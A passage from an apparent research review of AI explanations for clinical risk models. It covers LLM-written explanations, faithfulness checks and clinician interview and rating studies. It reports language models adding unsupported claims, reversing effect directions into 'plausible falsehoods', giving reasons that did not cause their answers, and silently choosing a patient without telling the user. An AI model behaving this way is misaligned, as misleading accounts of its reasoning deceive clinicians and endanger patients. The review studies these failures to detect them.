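The prediction model computed a risk of deterioration from two measurements. Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, was neither an input nor an output. The language model added it from general medical knowledge, and may be right about the patient. But a nurse who already suspected sepsis could take the mention of it as independent confirmation, although it rests on the same two measurements she has seen. A nurse who hadn't thought of sepsis might phone the doctor and report that the system has detected it.

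Developers try to keep language models from adding unsupported claims by restricting the prompt. In *Explainable artificial intelligence for postoperative analgesia risk stratification and clinical decision support*, the language model received only the prediction model's structured outputs, such as predicted probabilities and SHAP values, with instructions not to add diagnoses, treatment recommendations or causal inferences. Withholding information probably works better than giving instructions. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) told language models that a student's health had not affected a prediction about exams. GPT-4o mini still mentioned health in 28% of its texts for students in poor health, and nearly half of those mentions described health as affecting the outcome. When the researchers left health out of the prompt, the mentions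 almost disappeared.

### A language model that justifies its own answer

*Leveraging Large Language Models for Predicting Postoperative Acute Kidney Injury* gives a clinical example with no separate prediction model. A language model reads a description of an older surgical patient, including history, blood tests and records of the operation, then writes out the risk factors and its prediction. For the man on the ward, such a model might write:

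> This patient is at high risk of deterioration. He is 71 and had bowel surgery two days ago. He is breathing fast, and his heart rate and lactate are raised. Sepsis is possible.

Nobody can mark sepsis as an addition here, because there are no attributions to compare it with. The language model may have used sepsis to reach "high risk", or it may have mentioned sepsis because medical texts about such patients often do. The answer and the reasons come from the same network, but that doesn't mean the reasons produced the answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model can also give a different explanation when it gets the same input again.

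In *Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) used a conventional model to predict deaths in intensive care and a language model to explain the predictions. The language model received the patient's measurements and the predicted risk, but no attributions. Medical knowledge alone could not show which measurements the first model had relied on, so the explanation could only be a guess. A hospital could easily mistake this commentary on the patient for an explanation of the model.

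### Checking a text against the attributions

Researchers usually check written explanations automatically. A second language model reads the explanation and fills in a table with each input's rank, direction and measured value. An ordinary program then compares this table with the one in the prompt used to write the explanation. Van den Bulck and colleagues used a second model from a company whose models had written none of the explanations, and didn't show it the correct answers. When they checked 100 of its tables by hand, 94 were entirely correct.

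Scoring rules differ in how they treat vague values. Suppose a text covers three inputs, with the right value for one, the wrong value for another and only the word "high" for the third. Van den Bulck and colleagues leave out the third input and score the text one out of two. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) counts a missing value as correct, which gives two out of three. Under that rule, a text without numbers would get full marks for values.

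The automatic checks also test the size of an attribution only by its rank. A text that called lactate the overwhelming reason for the man's risk and respiratory rate a trivial one would pass, although their shares are 14 and 11 points. A separate completeness check looks for top inputs that the text omits. The sepsis sentence would pass that check too, since it names both inputs, in the right order and with the right direction.

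To catch an unsupported claim such as "developing sepsis", someone has to check where every statement came from. *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* recommends that software record which SHAP values, thresholds and knowledge-base entries contributed to each statement. Deciding what counts as an unsupported addition takes judgement. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026), a paper on automatically written clinical notes, distinguishes medical inference from fabrication. Calling a heart rate of 104 "fast" is an inference that any nurse would accept, but "developing sepsis" goes much further. Even a sound inference makes an explanation unfaithful if the text presents it as the model's reason.

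Cited sources need their own check, because a guideline can support a medical claim that had nothing to do with the prediction. Zhu and colleagues compared a single prompt with a four-step process that included a step for applying guidelines. The extra steps raised the score for use of guidelines from 0.14 to 0.76, but the overlap between the factors in the text and the three factors with the largest SHAP values fell from 0.17 to 0.08. The overlap score is the number of shared factors divided by the number that appear in either list, so two lists of three with one factor in common score 0.2. With the single prompt, half the texts shared no factor with SHAP's top three. The comparison covered only 14 patients and used a very small language model, llama3.2:3b, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger models.

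### How often the prose is wrong

Two systems from before 2025 established the approach. XAIstories, by Martens and colleagues, turned SHAP values and counterfactuals into short stories. Explingo, by Zytek and colleagues, added a second language model to grade the text. *How good is my story?* (2024) gave language models deliberately altered SHAP tables and found that they tended to "correct" the tables towards common sense. For example, the models struggled to report that past exam failures had counted in a student's favour.

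Newer models still do this, but the best do it much less often. Van den Bulck and colleagues had five language models explain the same 400 unfavourable decisions about credit, promotion, remedial classes and law school admission. Each explanation had to cover the three inputs with the largest SHAP values. The table shows how often the models got the details right.

| Language model | Measured values correct | Directions correct | Ranks correct |
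|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large (2512) | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |

These error rates are per input. With three directions per text, they imply that at most about 4% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's texts had at least one wrong direction, compared with at least 29% of GPT-4o mini's. A hospital that runs a small model on its own computers to protect patient data may therefore get much less reliable explanations than the best results suggest.

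Of the errors in direction, 86% presented a factor that had counted in the person's favour as a reason for the unfavourable decision. Van den Bulck and colleagues call a statement that sounds reasonable but contradicts the attributions a "plausible falsehood". In the employment data, one to five years of work experience always counted in the employee's favour, but GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 cases. Because more women than men had that much experience, its texts gave the right direction for the most important input for only 37% of women, compared with 70% of men. Leaving sex out of the prompt doesn't prevent these errors, because the work experience triggers them.

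None of these data were clinical, but the error could be dangerous in medicine. If a language model explained the pneumonia model that treated asthma as protective, and wrote that asthma "raises" risk instead of "lowers" it, the sentence would make medical sense but hide a fault that a faithful chart would reveal.

He and Martens included medical data, on diabetes and stroke, along with three other datasets. They had DeepSeek-V3 write 100 texts in each of four runs and took the worst run as their starting point. In that run, 31 of the 100 texts contained at least one error of rank, direction or value, including 13 of the 40 about diabetes or stroke. They then had language models revise the texts in response to automatic checks. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the number of texts with reported errors fell to 3. The final count came from the same kind of automatic check that had guided the revisions,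 so some of the improvement may reflect wording that was easier for the checker to parse. He and Martens did not look for errors that the checker had missed, although an earlier test of a similar checker had found no missed errors.

When He and Martens added a language model to suggest better transitions and a more logical flow, they lost most of the gain in faithfulness. Depending on the set-up, 25 or 28 texts were still unfaithful at the end. Some of the suggestions grouped similar inputs, which changed their order of importance, or reversed the direction of an input's effect to fit common sense.

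### Testing reasons that have no attributions behind them

*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) explains that the reasoning a language model gives for its answer can be correct and complete without having caused that answer. Researchers can't tell whether it did just by reading the text, so they have to change something and see whether the answer changes.

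*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* tested whether the clinical concepts that language models cite for their answers affect those answers. Six models answered 150 questions from a medical exam dataset and listed the concepts behind each answer. The researchers then removed one concept at a time from the question and asked it again. Only 23.3% of the removals changed the answer. Removals changed the answer less often when the original answer was correct (21%) than when it was incorrect (40%).

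That last result may partly reflect how the test works. If the man on the ward has two findings that would each justify "high risk", removing either one leaves the answer unchanged, and the test counts both as unused. Easy questions often contain several clues that point to the same answer. Wrong answers may also be less stable. One of the six models gave its usual answer in only 73% of repeated runs with nothing removed, so some changes after a deletion may have been due to chance. The 23.3% measures how often a single cited concept was necessary for an answer, which isn't quite the same as how often the models used it.

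Pairs of models agreed on the answer 81% of the time, but on average shared only 9% of the concepts they cited in their reasons. A hospital that asks two models for a second opinion could therefore get the same answer from both, but with different stated reasons. Some of the low overlap may come from models wording the same idea differently.

Another test adds text to the input instead of removing it. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) gives the example of a sentence saying that Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report. If adding the word "secretly" changes the model's judgement of Jordan, a faithful explanation should mention the secrecy. To test a clinical model, a researcher could add "the nurse is worried about him" to a patient's notes. If the model's answer changed from low to high risk but its explanation cited only lactate, the explanation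 would have left out the reason for the change.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) inserted misleading hints into medical questions put to closed-source models, which substantially reduced the models' accuracy. Acknowledging the hint in the explanation did not make the models less likely to follow it. In *Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing* (2025), a senior endocrinologist assessed a small set of cases. Some explanations closely matched the expert's judgement, while others sounded plausible but gave too much weight to weak or irrelevant signals.

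### Turning a question into a calculation

In a conversational interface, the clinician types a question and a language model chooses which explanation method to run. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla, 2026) describes such an interface for a heart disease model. The language model receives the question, part of the earlier conversation and a description of 20 functions, including SHAP, counterfactuals and a "what if" calculation. It returns a list of functions to run and a sentence describing what it will do. The system's own server runs the functions and displays the results in fixed templates. The language model never receives those results, so it can't misquote them, and the patient's record does not go to an outside company.

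When a nurse asks why the prediction model flagged a patient, the language model should request the prediction and the attributions for that patient. If the nurse then asks what the patient's risk would be with a normal lactate, the language model should run the "what if" calculation, which returns 12% in the two-input example.

Barbu and colleagues tested six language models on 343 conversational turns. The best, a version of Google's Gemma 4, chose correctly in 90% of them, and the worst, Kimi K2.5, in 72%. TalkToModel, an earlier system with a specially trained parser, interpreted at most 76.8% of questions correctly, though on a different test.

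The most worrying error occurred when a question didn't specify a patient. GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V4 Flash sometimes chose patient 0 or 1 without telling the user. A fixed template would then display a faithful explanation for the wrong person. Showing the patient's name and bed number with every answer would make this mistake easier to spot. Models also had trouble when a request conflicted with the earlier conversation. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite handled only 2 of 15 such cases correctly, compared with 13 for the best model.

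Some models also ran explanation functions when they should have declined the question, for instance when it was about treatment, prognosis or referral. If the nurse asks whether fluids would help, a "what if" result of 12% with normal lactate shows only how the prediction would change with a different lactate value. The nurse could mistake it for an answer about what fluids would do for the man.

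### What prose adds, for better and worse

A written explanation involves more interpretation of the attributions than a chart does, even when it has no factual errors. The writer has to choose a few inputs, put one first and connect them. A short bar chart also shows selected inputs in a set order, but the reader can still see that attributions of 14 and 11 are close. In prose, the same two values can be reduced to "mainly his lactate". In their study, He and Martens found that words such as "slightly", "marginally" and "minor" left the order of importance unclear. One of their texts listed four factors in the correct order but introduced the least important with "most critically".

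Connecting words such as "because" also imply causes. "Lactate adds 14 points to the predicted risk" describes the model, whereas "he is at risk because of his lactate" could describe his body. Van den Bulck and colleagues distinguish a narrative from a plain description partly because a narrative gives a cause-and-effect account of how the inputs led to the decision. A SHAP table contains no such account beyond the numbers, so the language model has to invent one or take it from general knowledge. Asking it for a narrative therefore nearly contradicts telling it to add nothing.

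Adding warnings to a short text also leaves less room for other information. In the law school data, Claude Sonnet 4.6 sometimes used part of its 250 words to state that gender and race had played no role in the decision. Those texts mentioned 11% of the less important inputs, compared with 24% for texts without the statement.

A written explanation can include details that an attribution chart leaves out, such as a rise in a patient's respiratory rate from 16 to 24 since the evening. It can also point out missing data. Zhu and colleagues had no lactate value for 81.5% of their test records, and they warn that a language model's explanation may sound more certain than the evidence allows unless it discloses such gaps. A written explanation can also easily convey uncertainty about the prediction, for example by noting that most patients with a 30% risk will not deteriorate.

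Text need not replace the chart. The 28 clinical experts consulted by Fong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CHiRPE*, preferred summaries that combined the two. Zhu and colleagues suggest pairing a check against attributions with text based on guidelines. For the man on the ward, a system could keep the sources of its statements apart:

> The model predicts a risk of 30%, compared with 5% for the average patient. Lactate adds 14 percentage points and respiratory rate adds 11. The patient's record shows that respiratory rate has risen from 16 to 24 since the evening, and that blood pressure and temperature are normal. Raised lactate and fast breathing after bowel surgery have several possible causes, including sepsis, but this is general medical information and not a finding of the model.

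A template can produce the first two parts without a language model. The third part still mentions sepsis, but the nurse can now see that the prediction model didn't detect it.

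## What clinicians ask for in interviews and design workshops

Developers can explain a prediction with many kinds of charts and text, and researchers often ask clinicians which would be useful. In a semi-structured interview, the researcher works from a list of topics but can follow up on anything the clinician mentions. In a think-aloud session, the clinician tries a prototype and says what she is looking for and what puzzles her. In co-design, clinicians comment on a prototype, the designers change it, and clinicians try the new version. The researchers then transcribe the recordings, label each passage by its content and group the labels into themes.

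Interviews and design workshops can show what clinicians need and why, but not how an explanation changes their decisions. The counts are also easy to misread. Rahman and colleagues report that seven of 14 clinicians wanted explanations to be simple, concise and optional, but the other seven didn't necessarily want long ones. They may not have raised the subject.

Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, found nothing substantially new after the 13th of their 15 interviews with German heart specialists and nurses, so they had probably heard most of the views held by people like their participants. However, one of the two interviewers had helped develop the prototype, so some participants may have softened their criticism of it.

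### Two explanations for the same alert

Explanation methods often give different reasons for the same prediction because they rest on different assumptions. Rahman and colleagues wanted to know what clinicians do when this happens. Their participants were seven doctors and seven nurses from intensive care units across Australia, half of them with more than 20 years' experience. Eleven had used decision support, but never an AI-based system. The other three still charted their patients' observations on paper.

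Each clinician saw two cases built from real hospital data. In both, the model had correctly predicted that the patient would trigger the hospital's early warning score. The prototype showed two lists of three factors, each from a different post hoc method. For one patient, Method 1 ranked the vital sign that triggered the alarm first, while Method 2 left it out. For the other, both lists included the triggering vital sign but ranked it differently. For the man on the surgical ward, a disagreement like the first patient's might mean that one list put his respiratory rate first and the other gave only his age, temperature and heart rate.

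The conflict didn't trouble most participants, who intended to examine the patient anyway. Of the 14, 12 said an explanation should prompt a review of the patient and be only one of many considerations. Three said different explanations can lead to the same decision. One senior doctor compared this to ordinary medicine, where separate pieces of evidence often support one conclusion. A senior nurse would take an alert seriously even with a poor explanation, because staff would have to work out what was wrong in any case. Six participants trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations.

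The senior doctor who accepted conflicting reasons also said that information out of context could be enough to make a clinician less certain. A neonatal specialist preferred one method because its list "fits with my ground truth", resolving the conflict by choosing the explanation that seemed more plausible. A junior doctor worried that such tools become "bargaining chips" between clinical teams, since people trust data on a screen more than a colleague's intuition. With two explanations available, each team could cite the one that supported its view.

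Rahman and colleagues conclude that clinicians may tolerate some discrepancy between explanations as long as the prediction is accurate and the explanations make clinical sense. But every alert in the study was correct, so going to see the patient was always the right response, whichever list the clinician believed. In practice, a nurse doesn't know whether the prediction is accurate, and on a ward with many false alarms, staff may use the explanation to decide how quickly to go, or whether to go at all. If one list points to a respiratory rate that someone has just mistyped and the other to falling blood pressure, the nurse has good reason to care which is right.

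The study also can't show which list was more faithful to the model. The researchers treated an explanation as more correct if it named the vital sign that triggered the alarm, which is a clinical standard. A model that predicts an alarm hours ahead may rely on something else, such as a slow rise in heart rate before the blood pressure drops, so the list that looked wrong could have described the model better.

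### When clinicians want an explanation

Six of the Australian participants said the need for an explanation depended on how complex the patient or the decision was. A paediatric nurse thought a suggested bed move needed less explanation than a diagnosis of pneumonia, which is easy to confuse with chronic lung disease. Two participants said junior staff needed explanations more than experienced staff did. Drawing on a published model of trust, Rahman and colleagues argue that explanations matter most while a tool is new, and less once users have seen it perform well. Nobody in the study had yet used an AI-based tool at work, so this is a prediction about how their needs would change.

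Clinicians are also likely to want an explanation when a prediction disagrees with their own judgment. For *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, 16 staff at an HIV clinic in South Carolina, including physicians, pharmacists and social workers, thought aloud while reviewing three fictional patients. The prototype rated each patient's risk of viral failure, when treatment no longer controls the virus, as low, medium or high. One participant would open the explanation only if the predicted risk differed from their own impression. The paper presents this as a general pattern but gives only that participant as an example. Rahman and colleagues describe senior clinicians in much the same way, so the pattern is plausible, but neither study measured how often participants opened an explanation.

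If clinicians do open explanations only when they disagree with the model, explanations won't help them catch an important kind of error, where they and the model are both wrong. Suppose a patient's new respiratory rate never reached the record, so his score stayed at 5%, and his nurse also thought he looked well. A chart explaining the score could have shown her that the model was still using the earlier measurement, but she would have had no reason to open it. When she disagrees with the model, she will open the chart, which may lead her to correct a mistake or to abandon a sound judgement.

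Other HIV staff wanted explanations to help them choose what to do. One wanted to see how much of a patient's risk came from drug use, missed medication or homelessness, so that a social worker could help with housing. A feature attribution doesn't show that housing would lower the risk, but the staff had their own reasons to think it would. Homeless patients have nowhere to receive deliveries of medicine, and they have more urgent worries. The chart would remind staff of a problem they already knew how to address. The same participant had little use for the risk estimate itself, since the patient's viral load already gave a good idea of the risk.

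Many clinicians don't feel they need an explanation. In *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications for computerised interpretation*, Hughes-Noehrer, Channer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 UK clinicians about electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Most distrusted the suggested diagnoses that ECG machines have long printed, and some had learned in medical school to ignore them. But most had no particular wish to understand how a future AI system reached its decisions, provided it was highly accurate.

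The clinicians had good practical reasons for not wanting explanations. In an emergency there is no time to think about a computer's reasoning, and one emergency doctor, already overwhelmed with information, wanted "to know less". Another pointed out that experienced clinicians read ECGs partly by instinct, which is also hard to explain. Doctors also act on blood results every day without asking how the laboratory's analyser works.

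The condition that the system be accurate is hard to apply to a single ECG. A hospital can show that a system is right 95% of the time, but the doctor still has to decide whether the ECG at hand is among the other 5%. The participants were familiar with such errors. One junior doctor recalled being terrified when a machine reported a STEMI, a serious type of heart attack, that the doctor could not find on the recording.

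The interviewers had also defined explainability very strictly, as full human comprehension of every step an algorithm takes to produce its output. No attribution chart or saliency map offers that. The same clinicians liked ECGs that showed abnormal stretches in warm colours and normal ones in cool colours. A coloured segment would at least have shown the frightened junior doctor where to look. But one participant said that highlighting automatically adds weight to the system's conclusion, and it would do so even if the conclusion were wrong. Another worried that it would draw attention away from the rest of the recording.

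### Units, normal ranges and time

Haas and colleagues tested explanations for a prototype that warns of decompensation, a sudden worsening of heart failure. The model estimates the risk from seven blood values. Twelve cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and an internist saw the same patient's prediction with a SHAP bar chart, a table of three counterfactual explanations and a rule with two conditions. The interviewers briefly explained how to read each one. Twelve of the 15 participants liked the SHAP chart best, mostly because they could take in the coloured bars quickly.

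Participants liked the chart, but seven were unsure about some aspect of the SHAP values, and one cardiologist with 25 years' experience said they didn't know what a SHAP value was. A short explanation usually cleared this up. The counterfactual table caused a more dangerous mistake. Six participants read its three rows as successive measurements, when they were alternative sets of values that would lower the predicted risk. A doctor who misread the table this way in practice could think that a deteriorating patient was recovering.

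Participants also disagreed about what the table was for. One cardiologist with 30 years' experience thought it showed "which therapeutic paths we should pursue". Others objected that doctors can't directly change NT-proBNP, a blood marker of strain on the heart, and that the table might prompt someone to give an unnecessary transfusion to raise haemoglobin. Clinicians would have to remove changes like these from the table before anyone used it to plan treatment.

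Some clinicians asked for information that the SHAP chart left out. One nurse wanted normal ranges beside the values. A cardiologist said that for several blood values the trend matters more than a single result. Another said that a risk of 83% meant little alone, but that a tenfold rise would be a reason to phone the patient. Haas and colleagues couldn't show such a rise, because they had trained the model on separate laboratory tests and the skin patch meant to measure the values continuously was still in development. On the ward, the equivalent would be to show that the man's risk rose from 12% at midnight to 30% at two.

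Ten of the 14 Australian clinicians likewise wanted timely data they could act on, including trends. In the HIV prototype, the time axis showed visit numbers instead of dates, and participants struggled to tell when the results were from. One also asked when staff had recorded details such as drug use. Staff don't update these at every visit, so an old entry can look current.

Familiar units can prevent some of this confusion. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* describes interviews with five psychologists at a Danish online clinic, who used a model that suggests which of four conditions to treat. The model was designed to combine patients' answers into scores resembling the questionnaire totals the psychologists use every day, and the explanation showed the influence of those scores. To show uncertainty, the software ran each prediction 100 times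 with small random parts of the network switched off and drew the results as violin plots, rounded shapes that are wider where more results fall. The psychologists mixed up the words "confidence" and "uncertainty" but generally read the plots correctly.

The explanation also drew several psychologists' attention to an answer they had missed. One fictional patient was afraid of heights and bridges, but his questionnaire totals were all low, so the psychologists found him hard to assess. The model suggested a specific phobia, mainly because he had answered yes to a question about having one. The psychologists could confirm this answer in the record straight away, so they didn't have to rely on the model for it.

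All five psychologists, however, wanted the patients' own written descriptions, which the model did not read. Those descriptions can reveal that someone is suicidal or is applying for the wrong treatment. One participant would let the model send patients on to an interview but never reject them. Another said, "I trust it more because I agree with it, or it agrees with me". Such agreement is weak evidence that the model is right when the psychologist and the model rely on the same questionnaires and both lack the patient's account.

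Even a clear chart is of little use if the reader doesn't understand its inputs. Between 2022 and 2024, 13 clinicians in Austria, Italy and Germany gave interviews about a system that would detect early cachexia, a dangerous wasting of the body, in scans of people with lung cancer. Seven called an explanation essential. When asked what it should contain, they most often wanted the features behind the decision. The interviewers then showed them a SHAP list of these features for an imaginary patient, with measurements of muscles, fat and organs. Ten of the 13 said they couldn't use it to judge whether the system was right. Some had called the features familiar but knew little more than their names.

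Only two participants felt able to check the result, and both worked in nuclear medicine, the specialty that reads these scans. The doctors who treat the patients, and would have to explain the result to them, usually work in other specialties and couldn't follow the chart. Some participants also misunderstood at first what "explanation" meant, and one took it to mean advice about nutrition. A developer who asked only whether they wanted explanations would have heard yes and built something other than what they had in mind.

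### From requests to a design

*An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians* (Jung, 2026) describes how a team turned such requests into a screen. The planned system will run on a tablet beside the patient's ventilation monitor and recommend settings for the ventilator, a machine that helps the patient breathe. The team first showed future users rough sketches of 17 kinds of explanation and asked which they preferred. Next to the recommendation, they chose to show how certain the system is and a warning when a measurement is highly unusual. Elsewhere on the interface, they chose to show which measurements were available, how much each influenced the recommendation, and a simplified set of rules.

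The designers put these three on a second level, which users could open if they wanted more detail. Four resident physicians and four intensive care nurses then worked through a prototype, discussed it and rated how understandable, suitable and attractive the explanations were. Both groups liked the first level. The physicians also found the second level useful, but the nurses thought it too detailed. With four people in each group, the difference may not hold for nurses and physicians generally, but it shows that one fixed screen is unlikely to suit everyone.

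The two items on the first level help the user decide whether to rely on a recommended setting, but they don't show why the system recommends it. Whether to rely on it may be the more urgent question at the bedside. An unusual-value warning would catch a respiratory rate of 240, but not a 24 typed in place of 14, because 24 is a possible value. Jung designed the screen independently of the project's choice of algorithm. This lets users influence the design early, but the eventual model may not be able to supply everything they chose. For example, a certainty figure is only useful if the system is right about as often as the figure indicates.

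Panigutti and colleagues had earlier prototyped, tested and redesigned an explanation interface for clinicians. Rahman and colleagues cite that study's finding that the interface could help novices avoid mistakes and support joint decisions. Testing matters because clinicians often can't describe a problem before they run into it. For example, clinicians in an opening interview would not have predicted that they might mistake the alternatives in the heart failure prototype for a time series.

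Changing the display can fix some problems, for example by replacing visit numbers with dates or adding a heading that identifies each counterfactual row as an alternative. Other problems come from the model itself. Torso fat would not be meaningful to a palliative care doctor in any layout, and a chart can't explain how a patient's written account influenced a prediction if the model's input didn't include it.

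### Requirements that recur and requirements that conflict

Six requirements came up in more than one study. The work a developer would have to do to meet them varies a good deal.

| What clinicians ask for | Where it came up | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| A short explanation first, with detail on request | Rahman and colleagues; Haas and colleagues; Jung | A layered screen |
| Trends and dates | Rahman and colleagues; Haas and colleagues; *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support* | Earlier values, with the time of each measurement |
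| Familiar units and scales | Haas and colleagues; *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* | Clear labels, normal ranges, or inputs that clinicians already use |
| The certainty of the prediction | Rahman and colleagues; *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*; Jung | A reliable way to estimate it |
| The patient's wider situation | Rahman and colleagues; *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*; *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* | New inputs, or a display of what the model leaves out |
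| Something to act on | Rahman and colleagues; Haas and colleagues; *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support* | Evidence about treatment, which attributions don't contain |

Clinicians want explanations to be both brief and complete. In the heart failure study, 10 of the 15 participants found the two-condition rule incomplete, but seven found the counterfactual table too dense or slow to read. Haas and colleagues therefore recommend showing the SHAP chart by default and letting readers click to open the table. This lets readers choose how much detail they see, but a hurried reader may never open the part that would reveal an error. Designers should put anything that could invalidate the prediction, such as a missing measurement, on the first screen.

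Clinicians also want explanations to fit their own reasoning, which is harder to reconcile with safety. Twelve of the 14 Australian participants linked this fit to trust. A developer could improve it by trying several explanation methods and keeping the one whose charts clinicians find most sensible, without checking which is most faithful to the model. With the pneumonia model that treated asthma as protective, this would favour a chart that hid the fault. Four of the 14 participants said that a plausible explanation could also challenge a clinician's view. It can do that only if developers leave in reasons that clinicians don't expect.

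Clinicians' wish for information they can act on creates a similar problem. One Australian nurse wanted the system to show up front that a patient had triggered a sepsis alert, rather than just an alert for temperature or heart rate. That would be more useful, but a model that predicts only deterioration provides no basis for a sepsis alert. Another nurse saw little value in listing the patient's length of stay, because everyone knows that long stays bring complications. Leaving it out would make the list shorter and easier to act on. But if length of stay was the main reason for the alert, a vital sign would top the list instead, and the nurse would go to the bedside expecting a change that might not be there.

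## How clinicians rate different kinds of explanation

Interview answers are hard to count because each interview runs differently. In a rating study, every participant answers the same questions about the same explanations, usually on a scale, so researchers can compare average scores. But different studies ask quite different questions, so their scores mean different things.

### How an opinion becomes a number

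A Likert item is a statement that people rate on a fixed scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. Brown and colleagues compared three kinds of explanation for a model that predicts deterioration, and scored the answers from −2 (disagree strongly) through 0 (neutral) to +2 (agree strongly). For example, if four nurses answered +2, +1, 0 and −1 to a statement that a chart increased their trust, the mean would be 0.5, halfway between neutral and agreeing somewhat.

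Averaging the ratings treats the steps between answers as equal, although moving a sceptic from "disagree" to "neutral" may take more persuasion than moving an enthusiast from "agree somewhat" to "agree strongly". This rarely matters when two explanations have very different mean scores, but it matters more when the means differ by only a fifth of a point, as they often do in these studies.

Some researchers borrow items from published questionnaires, such as the Explanation Satisfaction Scale by Hoffman and colleagues, which covers several qualities of an explanation. Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025), in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, adapted only two of its statements to avoid overwhelming doctors, who had to answer them for every case. Alam and Mueller (2021), in *Examining the effect of explanation on satisfaction and trust*, asked for six ratings at a time: satisfaction,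 trust, accuracy, sufficiency, usefulness and completeness.

Researchers measure trust especially unevenly, as a comparison of five studies shows.

| Study | What participants rated | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | Whether the explanation increased their trust in the model's predictions | −2 to +2 |
| Rago and colleagues | How much they would trust the explanation | 0 to 10 |
| Barbu and colleagues | Their trust in the outputs of an interface | 1 to 5 |
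| Alam and Mueller | Trust, as one of six ratings of a simulated diagnostic system | 1 to 21, then 1 to 7 |
| Bergomi and colleagues | Whether the explanation was understandable and helped them decide, with no item on trust | 1 to 6 |

Trust in an explanation and trust in a prediction can move in opposite directions, so converting all of these ratings to a common scale would not make them comparable. Suppose a chart shows a nurse that her patient's score depends on a mistyped respiratory rate. She has good reason to trust the chart and to stop trusting the score. Brown and colleagues asked whether the explanation increased trust in the prediction, and by that measure the chart would count as a failure. Reviewers who pooled such studies, as Gambetti and colleagues might have with their 31 evaluations, would be averaging answers to different questions.

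The System Usability Scale, which John Brooke devised in the 1980s, is a standard questionnaire for measuring usability. It has ten statements, each answered from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The odd-numbered statements are favourable, for example that the system is easy to use, and the even-numbered ones are unfavourable, for example that it is needlessly complex. The scorer subtracts 1 from each answer to a favourable statement and subtracts each answer to an unfavourable statement from 5, so every statement contributes 0 to 4 points. Multiplying the total by 2.5 gives a score from 0 to 100.

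Suppose the night nurse answers 4, 4, 3, 5 and 4 to the favourable statements about her monitoring system, and 2, 1, 2, 3 and 2 to the unfavourable ones. The favourable statements contribute 3 + 3 + 2 + 4 + 3 = 15 points and the unfavourable ones 3 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 3 = 15, so her score is 30 × 2.5 = 75. The score is not a percentage, so 75 doesn't mean that three quarters of the system works well.

Because the wording alternates, anyone who gives the same answer to all ten statements scores exactly 50, so a habit of agreeing can't produce a high score. The statements that Brown and colleagues used for each explanation were all favourable, so a participant who tends to agree would raise the averages for every kind of explanation, although this shouldn't affect the differences between them much.

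The System Usability Scale is a crude way to compare explanations. It covers the whole system, so software with a confusing chart could still score well if its patient list is clear. It also records only opinions, so it can't establish effectiveness or efficiency, two of the three parts of the ISO definition of usability.

### Attribution, counterfactuals and rules for patients at high risk

Brown and colleagues ran the most detailed of these comparisons and reported it in a July 2026 preprint. Sixty-two people at two American university health systems, in Wisconsin and Chicago, started the survey, and 39 finished it, taking 48 minutes on average. The 39 included 21 nurses, 11 doctors in training, 6 senior doctors and one person who did not give a role.

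The team built five synthetic cases from real patients in the top 5% of predicted risk. They altered some of the measurements to raise the risk, and a clinician checked that the altered cases were realistic. For each case, participants saw a table with 13 of the model's 55 inputs and ranked the five they thought best indicated the danger. They then saw a feature attribution, a counterfactual explanation and a rule-based explanation, one at a time in random order. After each one, they could change their ranking, and they rated their agreement with statements about trust and understanding.

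| Average per explanation | Attribution | Counterfactual | Rule-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increased my trust in the predictions (−2 to +2) | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Increased my understanding of the model (−2 to +2) | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| I understood the explanation (−2 to +2) | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Inputs ranked differently afterwards | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

Attribution scored highest on every measure, but by small margins. The researchers fitted a statistical model that gives each participant a separate baseline, so that generous raters don't distort the comparison. The model also adjusts for role, age, the order of the explanations and other factors. After these adjustments, attribution raised stated trust by 0.17 points more than counterfactuals and 0.21 points more than rules, and both differences were statistically significant. A difference of 0.17 is equivalent to about one answer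 in six moving up by one step.

At the end of the survey, participants rated each kind of explanation again, this time in general. Attribution again received the highest trust rating, 0.24 points above each of the others, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.059). The test was less sensitive because each participant now gave one rating per kind instead of five. Rules were now rated almost as easy to understand as attribution (0.82 compared with 0.85), while counterfactuals scored 0.55.

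The study's design may have helped attribution influence clinicians the most. Each attribution chart showed five to seven inputs, because it included those from the other two explanations, while a counterfactual showed three to five. A clinician who had overlooked an input therefore had at least as good a chance of noticing it on the attribution chart. The inputs had no correct ranking, so a changed ranking shows only that the explanation influenced the clinician, for better or worse. Brown and colleagues nonetheless take the changes as a sign that explanations can improve decisions.

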